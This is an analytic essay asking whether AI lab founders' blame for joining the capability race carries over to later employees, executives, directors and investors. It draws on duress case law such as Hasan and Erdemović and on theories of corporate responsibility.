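# Whether the fault of an AI lab's founders binds the employees, executives and investors who join later

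## The race excuse, the prior-fault objection and the people who came later

A handful of companies, known as AI labs, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The heads of several labs also warn that the technology could do enormous harm. When critics ask why the labs build it, the usual answer is that rivals would build it anyway, probably with less care. The race excuse is the claim that a lab, or someone in it, deserves no blame for dangerous AI work because competition forced them to do it.

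A common reply is that the founders of the labs helped to start the race, so they cannot now treat it as something that happened to them. However strong that reply is against founders, they are now a tiny fraction of the people involved. Most staff, and most of the money, arrived when the race was already running. Latecomers are people who joined, led, governed or funded a lab after its founders had entered the race. Whether the reply works against them is a separate and harder question.

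### Two pleas that sound alike

A current version of the plea comes from Dario Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. Since many actors can build it, a careful lab can do good by publishing its safety methods and by competing for recruits and customers on responsible conduct, so that other labs copy it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and concludes that such a lab can leave the world at less risk than if it did not exist. He considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He adds that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

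Most of that is a justification, which in law and philosophy means a claim that the act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard has a justification. An excuse is a claim that the act was wrong but the person is not to blame for it, as when someone helps with a violent robbery because a gunman is holding their child.

The race plea also comes in the second form, though labs rarely spell it out. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called building AI too fast "reckless", said that the industry must slow down, and blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. Amodei committed Anthropic to one step on its own, giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Limits on the pace itself would need other companies and, for some measures, governments. Together, these statements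 come close to an excuse that the present speed is wrong but no single lab can correct it, though Amodei does not draw that conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the same pressure in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will not pace the frontier alone, and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A prospectus exists to warn buyers of shares and should not be read as a moral defence, but this one does show what the pressure is supposed to be.

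The puzzle about latecomers is mostly about excuses, because a justification holds or fails for founders and new recruits alike. If Anthropic's work lowers the total risk, both are acting permissibly and neither needs an excuse. If the work raises the risk, the justification fails for both. An excuse, however, depends on what pressure a particular person was under and how that person came to be under it, so it can succeed for one colleague and fail for another.

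Some critics deny that there is much competitive pressure to cite as an excuse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers Amodei that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that Anthropic is currently winning the race it complains of. Being ahead does not remove the pressure, since a leader can lose its lead. But Amodei himself gives Karpf some support when he writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, that speaks well of the company, but it also suggests that Anthropic was able to resist the pressure on those occasions.

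### Earlier fault and the later excuse

Even if the pressure is real, the founders face the prior-fault bar, the rule that people may not use a predicament as an excuse if their own earlier blameworthy conduct helped to create it.

The rule rests on tracing, the idea that blame for an act done without proper control can be traced back to an earlier free choice. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may have been unable to brake in time, but nobody accepts this as a defence, because the driver was sober when choosing to drink and knew the car was outside. Tracing requires that the earlier choice was free and faulty, and that the person could foresee roughly where it would lead. A driver whose drink was spiked by a stranger made no such choice, so the blame cannot be traced back to one.

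The tracing argument is at least respectable when applied to a lab's founders. Nobody forced them to start a company. On foresight, Amodei recalls working on the risks of AI as early as 2016 and facing the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. Amodei also grants that being ahead "accelerates the field", which is close to admitting that a leading lab helps create the pressure it is under.

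The founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so they can say that the race had begun before they entered it, although they did add a competitor. And if founding the lab was justified, there was no prior fault, and the prior-fault objection does not apply. People who know the field well disagree about whether it was justified. The question about latecomers arises only if the founders were at fault, so we can assume for the sake of argument that they were.

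The bar can punish people for doing the right thing. A man might carelessly start a fire that threatens a town, and then burn his neighbour's field to stop it spreading. He is right to burn the field, but the bar strips him of his defence for doing so. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985), the American criminal-law scholar Paul Robinson proposed instead that the man keep his defence for burning the field but be held liable for starting the fire, according to what he knew or intended about the later harm when he started it.

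The choice between the two approaches matters a good deal for latecomers. Under Robinson's approach, people answer for their own earlier conduct, so someone who was at university when the lab opened does not answer for its founding. The prior-fault bar is less clear, because it could stop only the people who made the predicament from using this race as an excuse, or it could stop everyone in the lab, including newcomers.

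Tracing by itself does not support the second reading. For a researcher hired in 2026, the chain leads back to a founding that somebody else chose. Blaming the researcher for it would assign inherited fault, which rests on what predecessors did and not on any wrongful choice by the researcher. An objector who wants to avoid that has to find some other connection. The lab might itself be an agent that can carry blame from one generation of staff to the next, whoever takes over a role or an asset might take it subject to its history, or the researcher might have made a free choice when signing the contract.

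### How many people came later

Nearly all the people at Anthropic and OpenAI joined after the founding. Anthropic was founded in January 2021 and had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names seven co-founders as the members of the company that will hold the founders' special voting share. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and has about 4,500 employees.

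The number of people who came later changes little if the founders' generation includes the early staff, as one might argue it should because a lab of fifty people enters a race together. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, an undated article from the earlier hiring boom, put Anthropic at 300 people, up from 85 at the start of that year, and OpenAI at 770, up from 375. Even if all of those people had stayed, at least 94 per cent of Anthropic's present staff and about 83 per cent of OpenAI's would have joined after those headcounts. Some have surely left, so the true shares are higher.

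Most of the money came later still. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in May 2021, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. That was roughly 0.1% of the total of about $125 billion it had raised by late 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from SoftBank, NVIDIA and Amazon, more than ten years after the company was founded.

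### What each latecomer could plead

"The race forced us" covers very different situations, depending on who is talking.

| Latecomer | Pressure to plead | Who applies it | What refusal would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New researcher | Orders to make models more capable, because the lab cannot afford to fall behind | Managers, and to some degree colleagues | The job, future share awards, a say in how the work goes |
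| Successor chief executive | Computing bills that fall due whatever the lab sells; customers who would switch to a faster rival | Suppliers, lenders, customers and the board | Lost revenue, possible default, dismissal |
| Director | Shareholders' claims, and the fear that a veto would only hand the lead to another lab | Whoever elects and removes directors | The seat, some standing, perhaps a lawsuit |
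| Investor | Clients who expect returns, and competing funds ready to buy instead | Clients and the fund's own targets | A forgone profit |

Rivals hardly appear in the third column because they put pressure on the lab, and the lab, its backers or its creditors then put pressure on the individual. For a new researcher, pressure from the race takes the form of an ordinary instruction from an employer.

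Refusing that instruction can mean giving up a lot of pay. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people, mostly salaries and share awards. The £2.3 million is an average cost to the employer in one small office, and an ordinary researcher there may receive far less. Still, someone who can earn anything close to that can usually find other work. Losing a very large gain also differs from suffering a harm. High pay therefore explains why people stay, but it doesn't show that anyone forced them to.

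A successor chief executive can cite more pressure, because Anthropic owes payments for years on computing capacity, including capacity that it may never use. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that one equipment lease alone carries about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Failure to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others. Sacra puts the total of such commitments at about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. On that date the company had about $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so a new chief executive who slowed down would have some time before the money ran out. Some commitments are also easier to end than others. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, notes that either side can cancel the computing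 deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, on 90 days' notice. A founder still runs Anthropic, but any successor will face pressure that comes partly from commitments a predecessor signed.

A director's excuse depends heavily on the company's charter. The claim that the law obliges the board to put shareholders first would be harder to defend at Anthropic than at an ordinary corporation, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its prospectus, this status requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the board, so a director it chose can hardly claim to be controlled by profit-seeking shareholders. A director in one of the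 remaining seats has a somewhat better case, because the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of those directors.

Investors have the weakest excuse of the four groups. An investor who declines to buy gives up the chance of a profit, and Fried describes a company that wants every investor to know its product poses existential risks. Some investors also add to the pressure to race. Amazon, for example, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with each other.

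### Commercial rivalry is not duress

None of these pressures would amount to duress in a criminal court. Duress is the defence that a person broke the law because of a threat of death or serious injury, and falling behind a competitor is not such a threat. Necessity, the defence that breaking a rule was the only way to avoid a greater harm, looks closer to what labs say when they justify themselves. But courts usually require that the harm was imminent and that no lawful alternative was available. Both are defences to breaking the law, and training a powerful model is generally legal, so people at labs don't need either defence today.

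Competition also differs from a gunman's threat because a gunman wants his victim to do what he demands, whereas a rival lab demands nothing and would be delighted if Anthropic stopped. Competition is closer to a difficult circumstance than to a threat, though the people facing it also help create it.

The legal rules are useful analogies because courts have long had to decide, and give reasons for deciding, when people may rely on pressure that they, or others before them, helped to create. In one line of cases, people who willingly joined a criminal group cannot plead duress if they could have foreseen the compulsion. A lab is not a criminal group, so this reasoning applies to it only where it does not depend on the group being criminal.

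### Speaking for the lab and speaking for oneself

Much confusion about latecomers comes from the word "we". Amodei moves between "we", meaning Anthropic, and "I", which is natural for a founder who runs the company. A researcher hired last spring who says "if we stopped, somebody worse would take the lead" is in a different position from a founder who says the same thing. The researcher is giving the lab's excuse. A personal excuse would explain why the researcher took the job, what they could have refused, and what they would have lost by refusing.

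Whether a lab is excused and whether someone who works there is excused are separate questions. If a lab has lost the race excuse because of how it began, it cannot regain it by choosing a spokesperson who joined later. But this doesn't show that the spokesperson did anything wrong, because someone may have joined a blameworthy lab for good reasons and done only good work there. A lab with a good excuse may also employ people who have none, such as an engineer who skips a safety test out of ambition and then blames competition with China.

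Critics sometimes distinguish between the company and the people who work there. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the company's plan as a race to the most capable AI that it thinks it can control, then gives separate advice to Anthropic as an organization and to its employees as individuals. Employees can also distinguish their own choices from the company's. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the September 2026 resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who said that people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), replied in public that Coxon was right, and put the chance of that outcome above 10 per cent within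 ten years. Neither is a founder, and they hold much the same view of the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Only Hubinger's own reasons can explain that decision to stay, not the founders' choice in 2021.

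## How joining a group can cost a person the defence of duress

Criminal courts have often dealt with people in roughly a latecomer's position, who join a group that others founded, are later pressed by the group to commit a crime, and plead duress. Many courts apply the voluntary association rule, under which a person who willingly joins or stays with a criminal group when compulsion is foreseeable cannot plead duress by that group. Judges in Northern Ireland and England developed the modern version in a series of appeals between 1977 and 2005, and they changed their minds more than once about how much the newcomer had to know.

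### From the IRA to an escort agency

Fitzpatrick voluntarily joined the Irish Republican Army (IRA), a paramilitary organization fighting British rule in Northern Ireland. Some years later, on trial for robbery, he said the IRA had forced him to take part. According to a consultation paper by Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2006), the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal refused him the defence of duress because he had recklessly exposed himself to the risk of coercion. Under the ruling in *Regina v Fitzpatrick* (1977), even a member who has come to regret joining cannot cite the group's threats to excuse crimes he commits against his will, or to excuse his continued membership.

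The court reasoned that if it ruled the other way, members of a gang that shot deserters would have a better defence than members of a gang that let them go home. That is a good reason not to let membership serve as a defence, but a weaker reason to treat everyone who gets involved with criminals alike, since some of them do not know that the group uses violence on its own members.

The defendant in *R v Sharp* (1987) belonged to a gang that carried out armed robberies on small post offices. He said that he panicked when he saw that the others meant to use guns, and tried to pull out, but one of them threatened to blow his head off. During the raid one of the robbers killed a postmaster. The jury convicted Sharp of manslaughter, and the English Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal. The trial judge had said that merely joining a criminal enterprise was not enough to lose the defence of duress,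 and that the defendant had to appreciate what kind of enterprise it was and the attitudes of the people running it. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, held that a person loses the defence if he joined a gang voluntarily, knowing its nature and that it might press him to commit an offence, and was an active member when it did.

In *Regina v Shepherd* (1987) that test helped a defendant. Shepherd had joined a gang of shoplifters. After several outings he wanted to stop, and another member threatened him and his family with violence. The trial judge did not let the jury consider duress, and it convicted him of burglary. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. Lord Justice Mustill said that a person could join some kinds of criminal enterprise without suspecting that a change of heart might lead to "serious trouble". According to the case summary *R v Shepherd*, the court thought shoplifters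 very different from paramilitaries or armed robbers. It thought the jury might well have convicted Shepherd even if it had considered duress, but should have had the chance to decide whether he took the risk of violence simply by joining.

In *Regina v Baker and Ward* (1999) the same court went further in the joiner's favour. It held that a defendant lost the defence only if he had been aware that the group might use violence to make him commit the type of crime for which he was on trial. Someone who expected drug dealers to make him carry packages could therefore still plead duress if they made him rob a shop.

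The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, overruled that decision in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005). Hasan had been a driver and bodyguard at Claire Taeger's escort agency. By his account, a violent drug dealer, Frank Sullivan, became Taeger's boyfriend in the summer of 1999. In January 2000 Hasan forced his way into a client's house with a knife and tried to steal the contents of a safe. He admitted this at trial but said Sullivan had ambushed him outside his home, threatened his family and sent an armed man to make sure he did it. He also said Sullivan had boasted to him of three murders. The jury convicted Hasan, and the judge sentenced him to nine years. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, partly because nobody had asked the jury whether he foresaw being threatened into committing that type of crime, but the Lords restored it.

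Lord Bingham, who gave the main opinion on duress, said the defence is unavailable to anyone who "becomes or remains associated" with people engaged in crime when he knows, or ought reasonably to know, that they or their associates may use compulsion on him. This applies whatever they might compel him to do.

"Remains" is an important word in a case like this one. On Hasan's evidence he was working for Taeger before Sullivan appeared, so taking the job did not expose him to a danger he could have seen at the time. What could count against him was what he did after he learned who Sullivan was. (He also said that he had stopped working for Taeger by November 1999, and nobody can tell from the verdict exactly why the jury rejected his defence. The judge had put four questions to them, and an answer against Hasan on any one of them would have been enough.)

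Baroness Hale, another of the five judges, wanted a narrower rule. She would deny duress to people who choose to join criminal gangs, but not to someone who has a quite different reason for being close to a violent person and then finds it hard to get away. Her example was a woman with an abusive husband. The woman may know that he will use threats to make her cook his dinner, but Baroness Hale saw no reason to refuse her a defence when he uses them to make her steal. She therefore thought that a person should lose the defence only if they could foresee being compelled to commit crimes of some sort. Her example is a convincing answer to Lord Bingham, who had found it hard to imagine anyone coercing another person to act lawfully. A writer for the legal website Family Law regrets that her colleagues passed over the point.

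### Willing entry, a dangerous group and what the joiner knew

The rule depends on willing entry, as an old Indian provision shows. Section 94 of the Indian Penal Code of 1860 excuses most crimes that a person commits under a threat of instant death. India kept the rule and its explanations when it replaced the code in 2023. The explanations concern dacoits, the members of armed robber gangs. A man who joins such a gang of his own accord, knowing its character, cannot later plead that his associates compelled him to commit a crime. Even a man who joined because the gang threatened to beat him loses the defence. But a smith keeps the defence if the gang seizes him and forces him, on pain of instant death, to break open the door of a house with his tools. Even if the smith and the willing recruit face the same threat, the law treats them differently because of how each came to be with the gang.

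Courts sometimes rely on a voluntary choice made before the person joined the group. In *R v Calderwood and Moore* (1983), which the Law Reform Commission also reviews, a defendant in Northern Ireland said that he had never joined the organization voluntarily. The court replied that he had voluntarily kept company with violent criminals, and so had risked being forced first to join and then to commit crimes. This is the tracing method described earlier for drunk drivers, with an extra step between the first choice and the crime. Each extra step makes it less plausible that the person could foresee where the first choice would lead.

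The character of the group matters because it affects what a joiner can expect. New Zealand's statute withheld the defence from any party to an "association or conspiracy" that made him subject to compulsion. In *R v Joyce* (1968) the country's Court of Appeal noted that, read literally, this would exclude members of any association at all, and confined it to associations whose very nature would have led a reasonable man to foresee possible compulsion. Lord Justice Dyson took a similar view in the English case *R v Ali*, according to *Criminal Law* (2008), a note in the New Law Journal. To lose the defence, a person must have been able to foresee compulsion by threats of violence, whatever the threatener's line of business. On this view, a group's criminality matters mainly because it makes such threats foreseeable.

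Lawyers disagree most about what the joiner must have known. Lord Bingham's "ought reasonably to know" test denies the defence even to people who never saw the danger but should have. The Law Reform Commission reports the legal writer Elliott's objection that the law should not punish naive defendants for their stupidity. The Commission replies that society can expect anyone who joins a criminal organization to take reasonable care about whether it uses violence. It provisionally recommended denying the defence to people who ought reasonably to have foreseen the likelihood of threats. That seems fair enough for criminal organizations, because people who set out to break the law with others have little claim to the benefit of the doubt, but it would be harsh on anyone who joined for an innocent reason.

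The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, sets a higher bar than English law for removing the defence. A person loses it by recklessly entering a situation in which duress was probable. The code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so it isn't enough that the person ought to have noticed the danger, and someone with a good enough reason for running the risk is not reckless. A youth worker who spends her evenings with a gang to get teenagers out of it knows that its members may threaten her, but she is not reckless if the work justifies the danger. A person who was merely negligent about the danger loses the defence only when negligence is also enough to convict for the crime itself. This avoids an oddity of the English rule, under which a careless choice of company can leave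 someone with no defence to a serious crime that requires intent.

The English Law Commission similarly proposed in 1977 to deny the defence only to people who had entered the situation "without reasonable cause". Lord Bingham's formula has no exception for people who had reasonable cause.

Whether a person loses the defence also depends on who makes the threat. Lord Bingham's formula covers compulsion by the person's associates or by their associates. The Law Reform Commission of Victoria, in Australia, recommended a rule that applies when the threat comes from, or on behalf of, someone with whom the accused is voluntarily associating to carry out that kind of conduct. If a complete stranger puts a gun to a shoplifter's head and makes him rob a bank, neither formula takes away his defence. Although he was already breaking the law, associating with shoplifters did not expose him to that threat.

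### Joining a unit formed to commit crimes

International courts have also considered duress in cases involving far worse crimes. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army's 10th Sabotage Unit, killed about 70 unarmed Muslim civilians on 16 July 1995 at the Branjevo farm near Pilica in Bosnia. He pleaded guilty but said he would have been killed if he had refused. A majority of the appeal judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that duress can never be a full defence to killing innocent people, though it can reduce the sentence.

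The presiding judge, Antonio Cassese, disagreed. In the *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997), he argued that duress could excuse even such killings in exceptional cases, under four strict conditions. The defendant must have faced an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb, had no adequate way to avert it, committed a crime that was not out of proportion to the threat, and not brought the situation about voluntarily.

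Cassese spelled out what that last condition means in armed conflict. Duress is not available to anyone who "freely and knowingly" joined a unit or organization set on violating humanitarian law, the body of rules that protects people in war. Because Erdemović had enlisted voluntarily, Cassese would have sent the case to trial and told the trial judges to consider this condition before the others. They would have had to decide whether the unit was purposefully intent on such crimes, and whether Erdemović knew or should have known this when he joined. If he found out only later, they would have had to decide whether he then failed to leave or otherwise disengage. If he had knowingly joined or stayed, he could not plead duress, even if the threat he later faced was real.

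Cassese was willing to excuse some killings under duress because a firing squad's victims may be certain to die whatever one member does, so a soldier who refuses adds his own death and saves nobody. Of the arguments in these cases, this is the closest to the race excuse, the claim that rivals would build dangerous AI anyway. But Cassese applied it only to a soldier whose own life was in danger, and not to one who had knowingly joined a unit formed for such killings.

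Cassese drew the condition from cases after the Second World War. In one, a colonel in the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary wing, pleaded duress for taking part in attacks on synagogues in November 1938. The German Supreme Court in the British occupation zone ruled that, as a long-standing party member, he knew its programme and methods and had to expect such orders from the start. French courts took the same view of Paul Touvier, an official of the wartime militia that worked with the Nazi occupiers. They held that he had joined voluntarily and that everyone knew membership meant submitting to the occupiers' wishes, as the German legal scholar Kai Ambos explains in *Other Grounds for Excluding Criminal Responsibility*. They also found that nobody had forced him.

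American judges at Nuremberg stated the general idea in the trial of the leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS killing squads. According to the judgment, which Harvard Law School has published online, whoever willingly joins an illegal enterprise "is charged with the natural development of that unlawful undertaking". This standard is severe because it makes a member answer for more than what the group was doing when he joined. But it concerns where the enterprise was heading, and he could have chosen not to join.

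### Why the founders' guilt stays with the founders

The reasoning in these cases does not depend on what a group's founders did. Fitzpatrick lost his defence because he chose to join the IRA and could see what membership might involve. The gang that seized the Indian smith also had guilty founders, but he kept his defence. If founders' guilt passed to everyone who later did the group's work, the smith would have lost it.

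The rule also applies only to what happens after a person joins. Lord Bingham denied the defence for acts that a person's associates compel him to do "thereafter". Fitzpatrick had to answer for the robbery at which he was present, but the rule did not make him guilty of anything the IRA had done before he joined. A recruit's fault, if any, is voluntary exposure, which means choosing to enter a situation where he knows, or should know, that he will be pressed to do wrong. This differs from the founder's fault, which is helping to create the situation.

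The group's past still matters because it is evidence of what a newcomer could foresee. The party had a record, so the SA colonel could not claim surprise. In this respect a latecomer can be worse placed than a founder. Founders may honestly misjudge what their organization will become, whereas someone who joins in its tenth year can look at what it did in the first nine. The latecomer has usually done much less to create the danger, but there is no reason to expect these two differences to cancel out.

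Some of the rule's severity is meant to deter people from joining rather than to be fair to those who do. Lord Bingham said that the law's policy must be to discourage association with known criminals. Taking away the defence may serve that policy even if it is too hard on a few people. Robinson's alternative holds people liable for causing their predicament according to what they knew or intended at the time, so someone who had only been careless about whom he associated with would not be liable for an intentional burglary. Anyone who applies the English rule to moral questions should adopt the part about choice and foresight but be wary of the part about deterrence. We all want fewer people to join armed gangs, but whether fewer people should join AI labs is part of the dispute between the labs and their critics.

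### Where gangs and labs differ

A lab's work is mostly lawful, which weakens the analogy with a criminal gang more than anything else does. Joining a gang of armed robbers is wrong whatever happens afterwards, so a court need not spend long on the recruit's reasons. Because joining a company that trains AI models is not wrong on its face, a critic has to show that it was wrong for this person, at this company, for this kind of work.

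In *R v Ali*, Lord Justice Dyson cared about whether compulsion was foreseeable, not about the nature of the threatener's activity. But he was talking about compulsion by violence, which is a reason to stay away from almost any line of work. His reasoning does not help the critic with ordinary pressure to follow instructions and meet deadlines, which comes with nearly every job. If foreseeing such pressure ruled it out as an excuse, nobody who accepted a job could plead pressure at work. That would make, on a larger scale, the mistake that the New Zealand court avoided in *Joyce*.

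To apply to lawful employers, the rule needs to be changed so that joining counts as a fault only if the recruit should have expected pressure to do something seriously wrong and had no good enough reason to join anyway. Baroness Hale and the drafters of the Model Penal Code both allowed for good reasons, and an employee who joined a lab to make it safer will want to argue that this was one.

The reason for the rule has little to do with who applies the pressure, so it matters less that the pressure on a lab comes largely from outside rivals. A man who joins a smuggler's crew, knowing that a rival gang boards smugglers' boats and forces the crews to carry its weapons, has exposed himself to coercion just as knowingly as if his own captain had been the threat. On a strict reading of *Hasan*, labs do fall outside the rule, because a competitor is not an associate. But the Model Penal Code refers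 to situations and does not mention associates, and Cassese would also have refused the defence to a soldier who had "in any other way" put himself in a situation that he knew would involve unlawful executions. Lab employees also usually experience the pressure of the race as instructions from a manager, who is an associate.

The court's argument in *Fitzpatrick* applies to some extent here too. Just as a gang could strengthen its members' excuse by making its discipline more brutal, a lab can strengthen its own by signing contracts for computing power that would ruin it if it slowed down. If we accepted such pressure as an excuse without asking where it came from, the labs that had made the most binding commitments would have the best excuse. The comparison is imperfect, because a lab may need the computing power for good reasons and can't control how fast its rivals move. Still, it can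 be hard to distinguish outside pressure from pressure the lab has created itself.

There is a separate reason to doubt that the race between AI labs excuses anyone. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Defences* (2018) describes a man named Cole who borrowed from a loan shark. The lender threatened Cole and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid the loan, so Cole robbed several building societies. The Court of Appeal refused him the defence of duress in 1994 because the lender had demanded money and had not told him to commit a crime. A rival lab does not even demand money. But this problem applies to the founders as much as to later recruits, so it does not affect whether the recruits are in a different position.

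No one threatens lab employees with violence. This mostly weakens the employee's analogy to duress, though a defender of the labs might say it makes the gang cases irrelevant. The voluntary association rule removes a defence that a person would otherwise have had, and an employee who fears losing a job or a share award never had that defence.

Moral blame is more flexible than criminal liability. We may blame a person somewhat less for doing wrong to keep a job, particularly if a family depended on the salary, without thinking the person blameless. Voluntary exposure to that pressure can reduce this partial excuse. The excuse might shrink very little for someone who had few other offers, and almost disappear for someone who turned down comparable work elsewhere.

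The trials of German industrialists after 1945 are closer to the case of a business under pressure. Executives said that the Nazi state had left them no choice. Ambos reports that the tribunal in the *Flick* case accepted this plea from four defendants but rejected it for Flick and his co-defendant Weiss, because they had taken an active part in exploiting Russian prisoners of war. In the trial of executives of the chemical company IG Farben, the judges also refused the plea to anyone who had gone beyond what an order required or had acted on his own initiative. A dictatorship can do much worse things to a business than a competitor can, so these cases don't support treating market pressure as an excuse. But the limit they set makes sense for labs too, because even if competition excused some haste, it would not excuse more haste than competition required.

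The absence of violence also makes a lab easier to leave. Shepherd said he kept stealing because another member had threatened his family, and Fitzpatrick said the IRA had forced him. Lab employees who come to believe their work is wrong can resign without fearing for their lives. If they stay, they need to give another reason, such as the good they can still do from inside.

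## Whether a lab's blame outlasts its founders and reaches new members

In the gang cases, the founders' guilt does not pass to recruits, so a critic who wants to blame a researcher hired last year for the founding of an AI lab needs another argument. The obvious one is that the lab itself did wrong when it entered the race, is still to blame now that most of its people have changed, and shares that blame with everyone who works there. The last step is a separate claim and much harder to defend, though people who are convinced that a company can stay guilty often assume that its staff must share the guilt.

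### Can an organization be to blame?

The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies can deserve blame. A company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and a set of policies that mark some decisions as the company's own. French imagined the executives of Gulf Oil voting to join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for voting yes, but if they follow the company's procedures and the decision fits its policies, then Gulf Oil has joined the cartel for its own reasons. In later work French distinguished such bodies from mere collections of people, such as the crowd at a bus stop, which becomes a different crowd when its members change. An oil company that replaces its whole staff over forty years is still the same company and still has the same debts.

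In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea of a group agent, an organization that can form aims and make decisions through its own procedures. They point out that a group can reach a conclusion none of its members accepts. In an example Pettit has used, the workers who own a firm must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the firm should buy it only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

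| | Serious danger? | Would the device work? | Bearable loss? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The workers unanimously reject the device if they vote on it directly, but the firm buys it if they vote on the three questions and accept what follows from the answers. A group that wants to give consistent reasons for its actions will sometimes have to decide question by question, so we can't always infer its judgements from those of its members. List and Pettit think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and weigh the options, and controls which one it takes. A large AI lab meets those conditions if any company does, since its committees debate which risks to accept and it publishes their conclusions.

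They also have a practical reason for blaming groups. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, and nearly two hundred people died. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts convicted nobody. If only individuals can be to blame, the total blame for a disaster like that can be much less than seems warranted.

Many people reject all this. The Welsh philosopher H. D. Lewis wrote in *Collective Responsibility* (1948), when people were still arguing over the guilt of the German nation, that few ethical principles seemed to him as certain as the principle that nobody can be morally responsible for what someone else does. The legal scholar Albert Alschuler has compared blaming a corporation to blaming a dagger or a fountain pen. The comparison is weak because a corporation, unlike a dagger, can have a procedure for hearing objections.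 The sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that individual people make all of a company's decisions, and that blaming the company can let those people off.

Whether a group can itself be to blame matters fairly little to people who join a lab later. If only individuals can be to blame, the lab has no blame of its own to pass on, and the founders' fault stays with the founders. The critic needs List and Pettit to be right that groups can be to blame, so we can suppose for the sake of argument that they are.

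### How long a company stays guilty

Even if a company can do wrong, it may later change so much that blaming it makes no sense. American criminal law never treats a company as having changed that much. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis explains in *Successor Identity* (2019) that a company that merges with a criminal company, or splits off from one, automatically inherits its criminal liability. New owners, new managers and better compliance make no legal difference, though they may persuade a prosecutor to be lenient.

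American courts once compared the dissolution of a company to the death of a person and held that its criminal liability ended then. Courts and legislatures later adopted the rule that liability survives, which they took from civil law, where it protects creditors. In 1989 a federal appeals court held that a Texas bank could not escape punishment by merging with another bank. The main gap in the rule is that someone who buys a company's assets, but not the company itself, usually does not take on its liabilities, although some states make an exception when the sale is in effect a merger.

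The rule stops companies from shedding their guilt through paperwork, but Diamantis thinks it also punishes the innocent. A large company with excellent controls might buy a small one when neither knows that an employee of the small company has committed a crime. The buyer brings the business under its own controls, as the public should want, but the law can still punish the buyer for a crime it had no chance to prevent. Because reform earns no legal relief, investigating the past is risky, which gives the buyer a reason not to investigate.

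*Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law* (Diamantis 2019) proposes replacing this rule with a two-step test. A court should identify the feature of the organization that caused the crime, such as a bad culture or inadequate controls, and then ask whether the present company still has it. If so, the company is still the criminal and the court may punish it. No company can be punished for the crime if none has inherited that feature.

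His example is a bank named Fells Wargo, closely modelled on a real one, whose staff opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. They did this because the bank's sales culture pressed them to open eight accounts per customer or be fired. The bank forced out its chief executive, added "Re-Established" to its name, and sold its wealth-management division to another bank. The renamed bank is still guilty because the sales culture survived the changes of name and chief executive. The bank that bought the division is innocent, provided the sales culture had never spread to the division.

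Diamantis gives changes of staff very little weight. He cites organizational research which finds that people adapt to the company they join, so replacing them seldom changes how it behaves. He makes an exception for the rare company whose misconduct came from one person, which can reform by firing that person. By his reasoning, any other lab could remain as guilty as before even after replacing all its founders, and it could also reform without replacing any of them.

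Some psychological research supports him. De Freitas and colleagues (2016) told people about a school in Nazi Germany whose administrators were replaced. The school started out teaching either Nazi ideology or ordinary academic subjects, then either continued or switched to the other. People were more likely to say that it had become a different school when the moral character of its teaching changed. Replacing the administrators did not have that effect.

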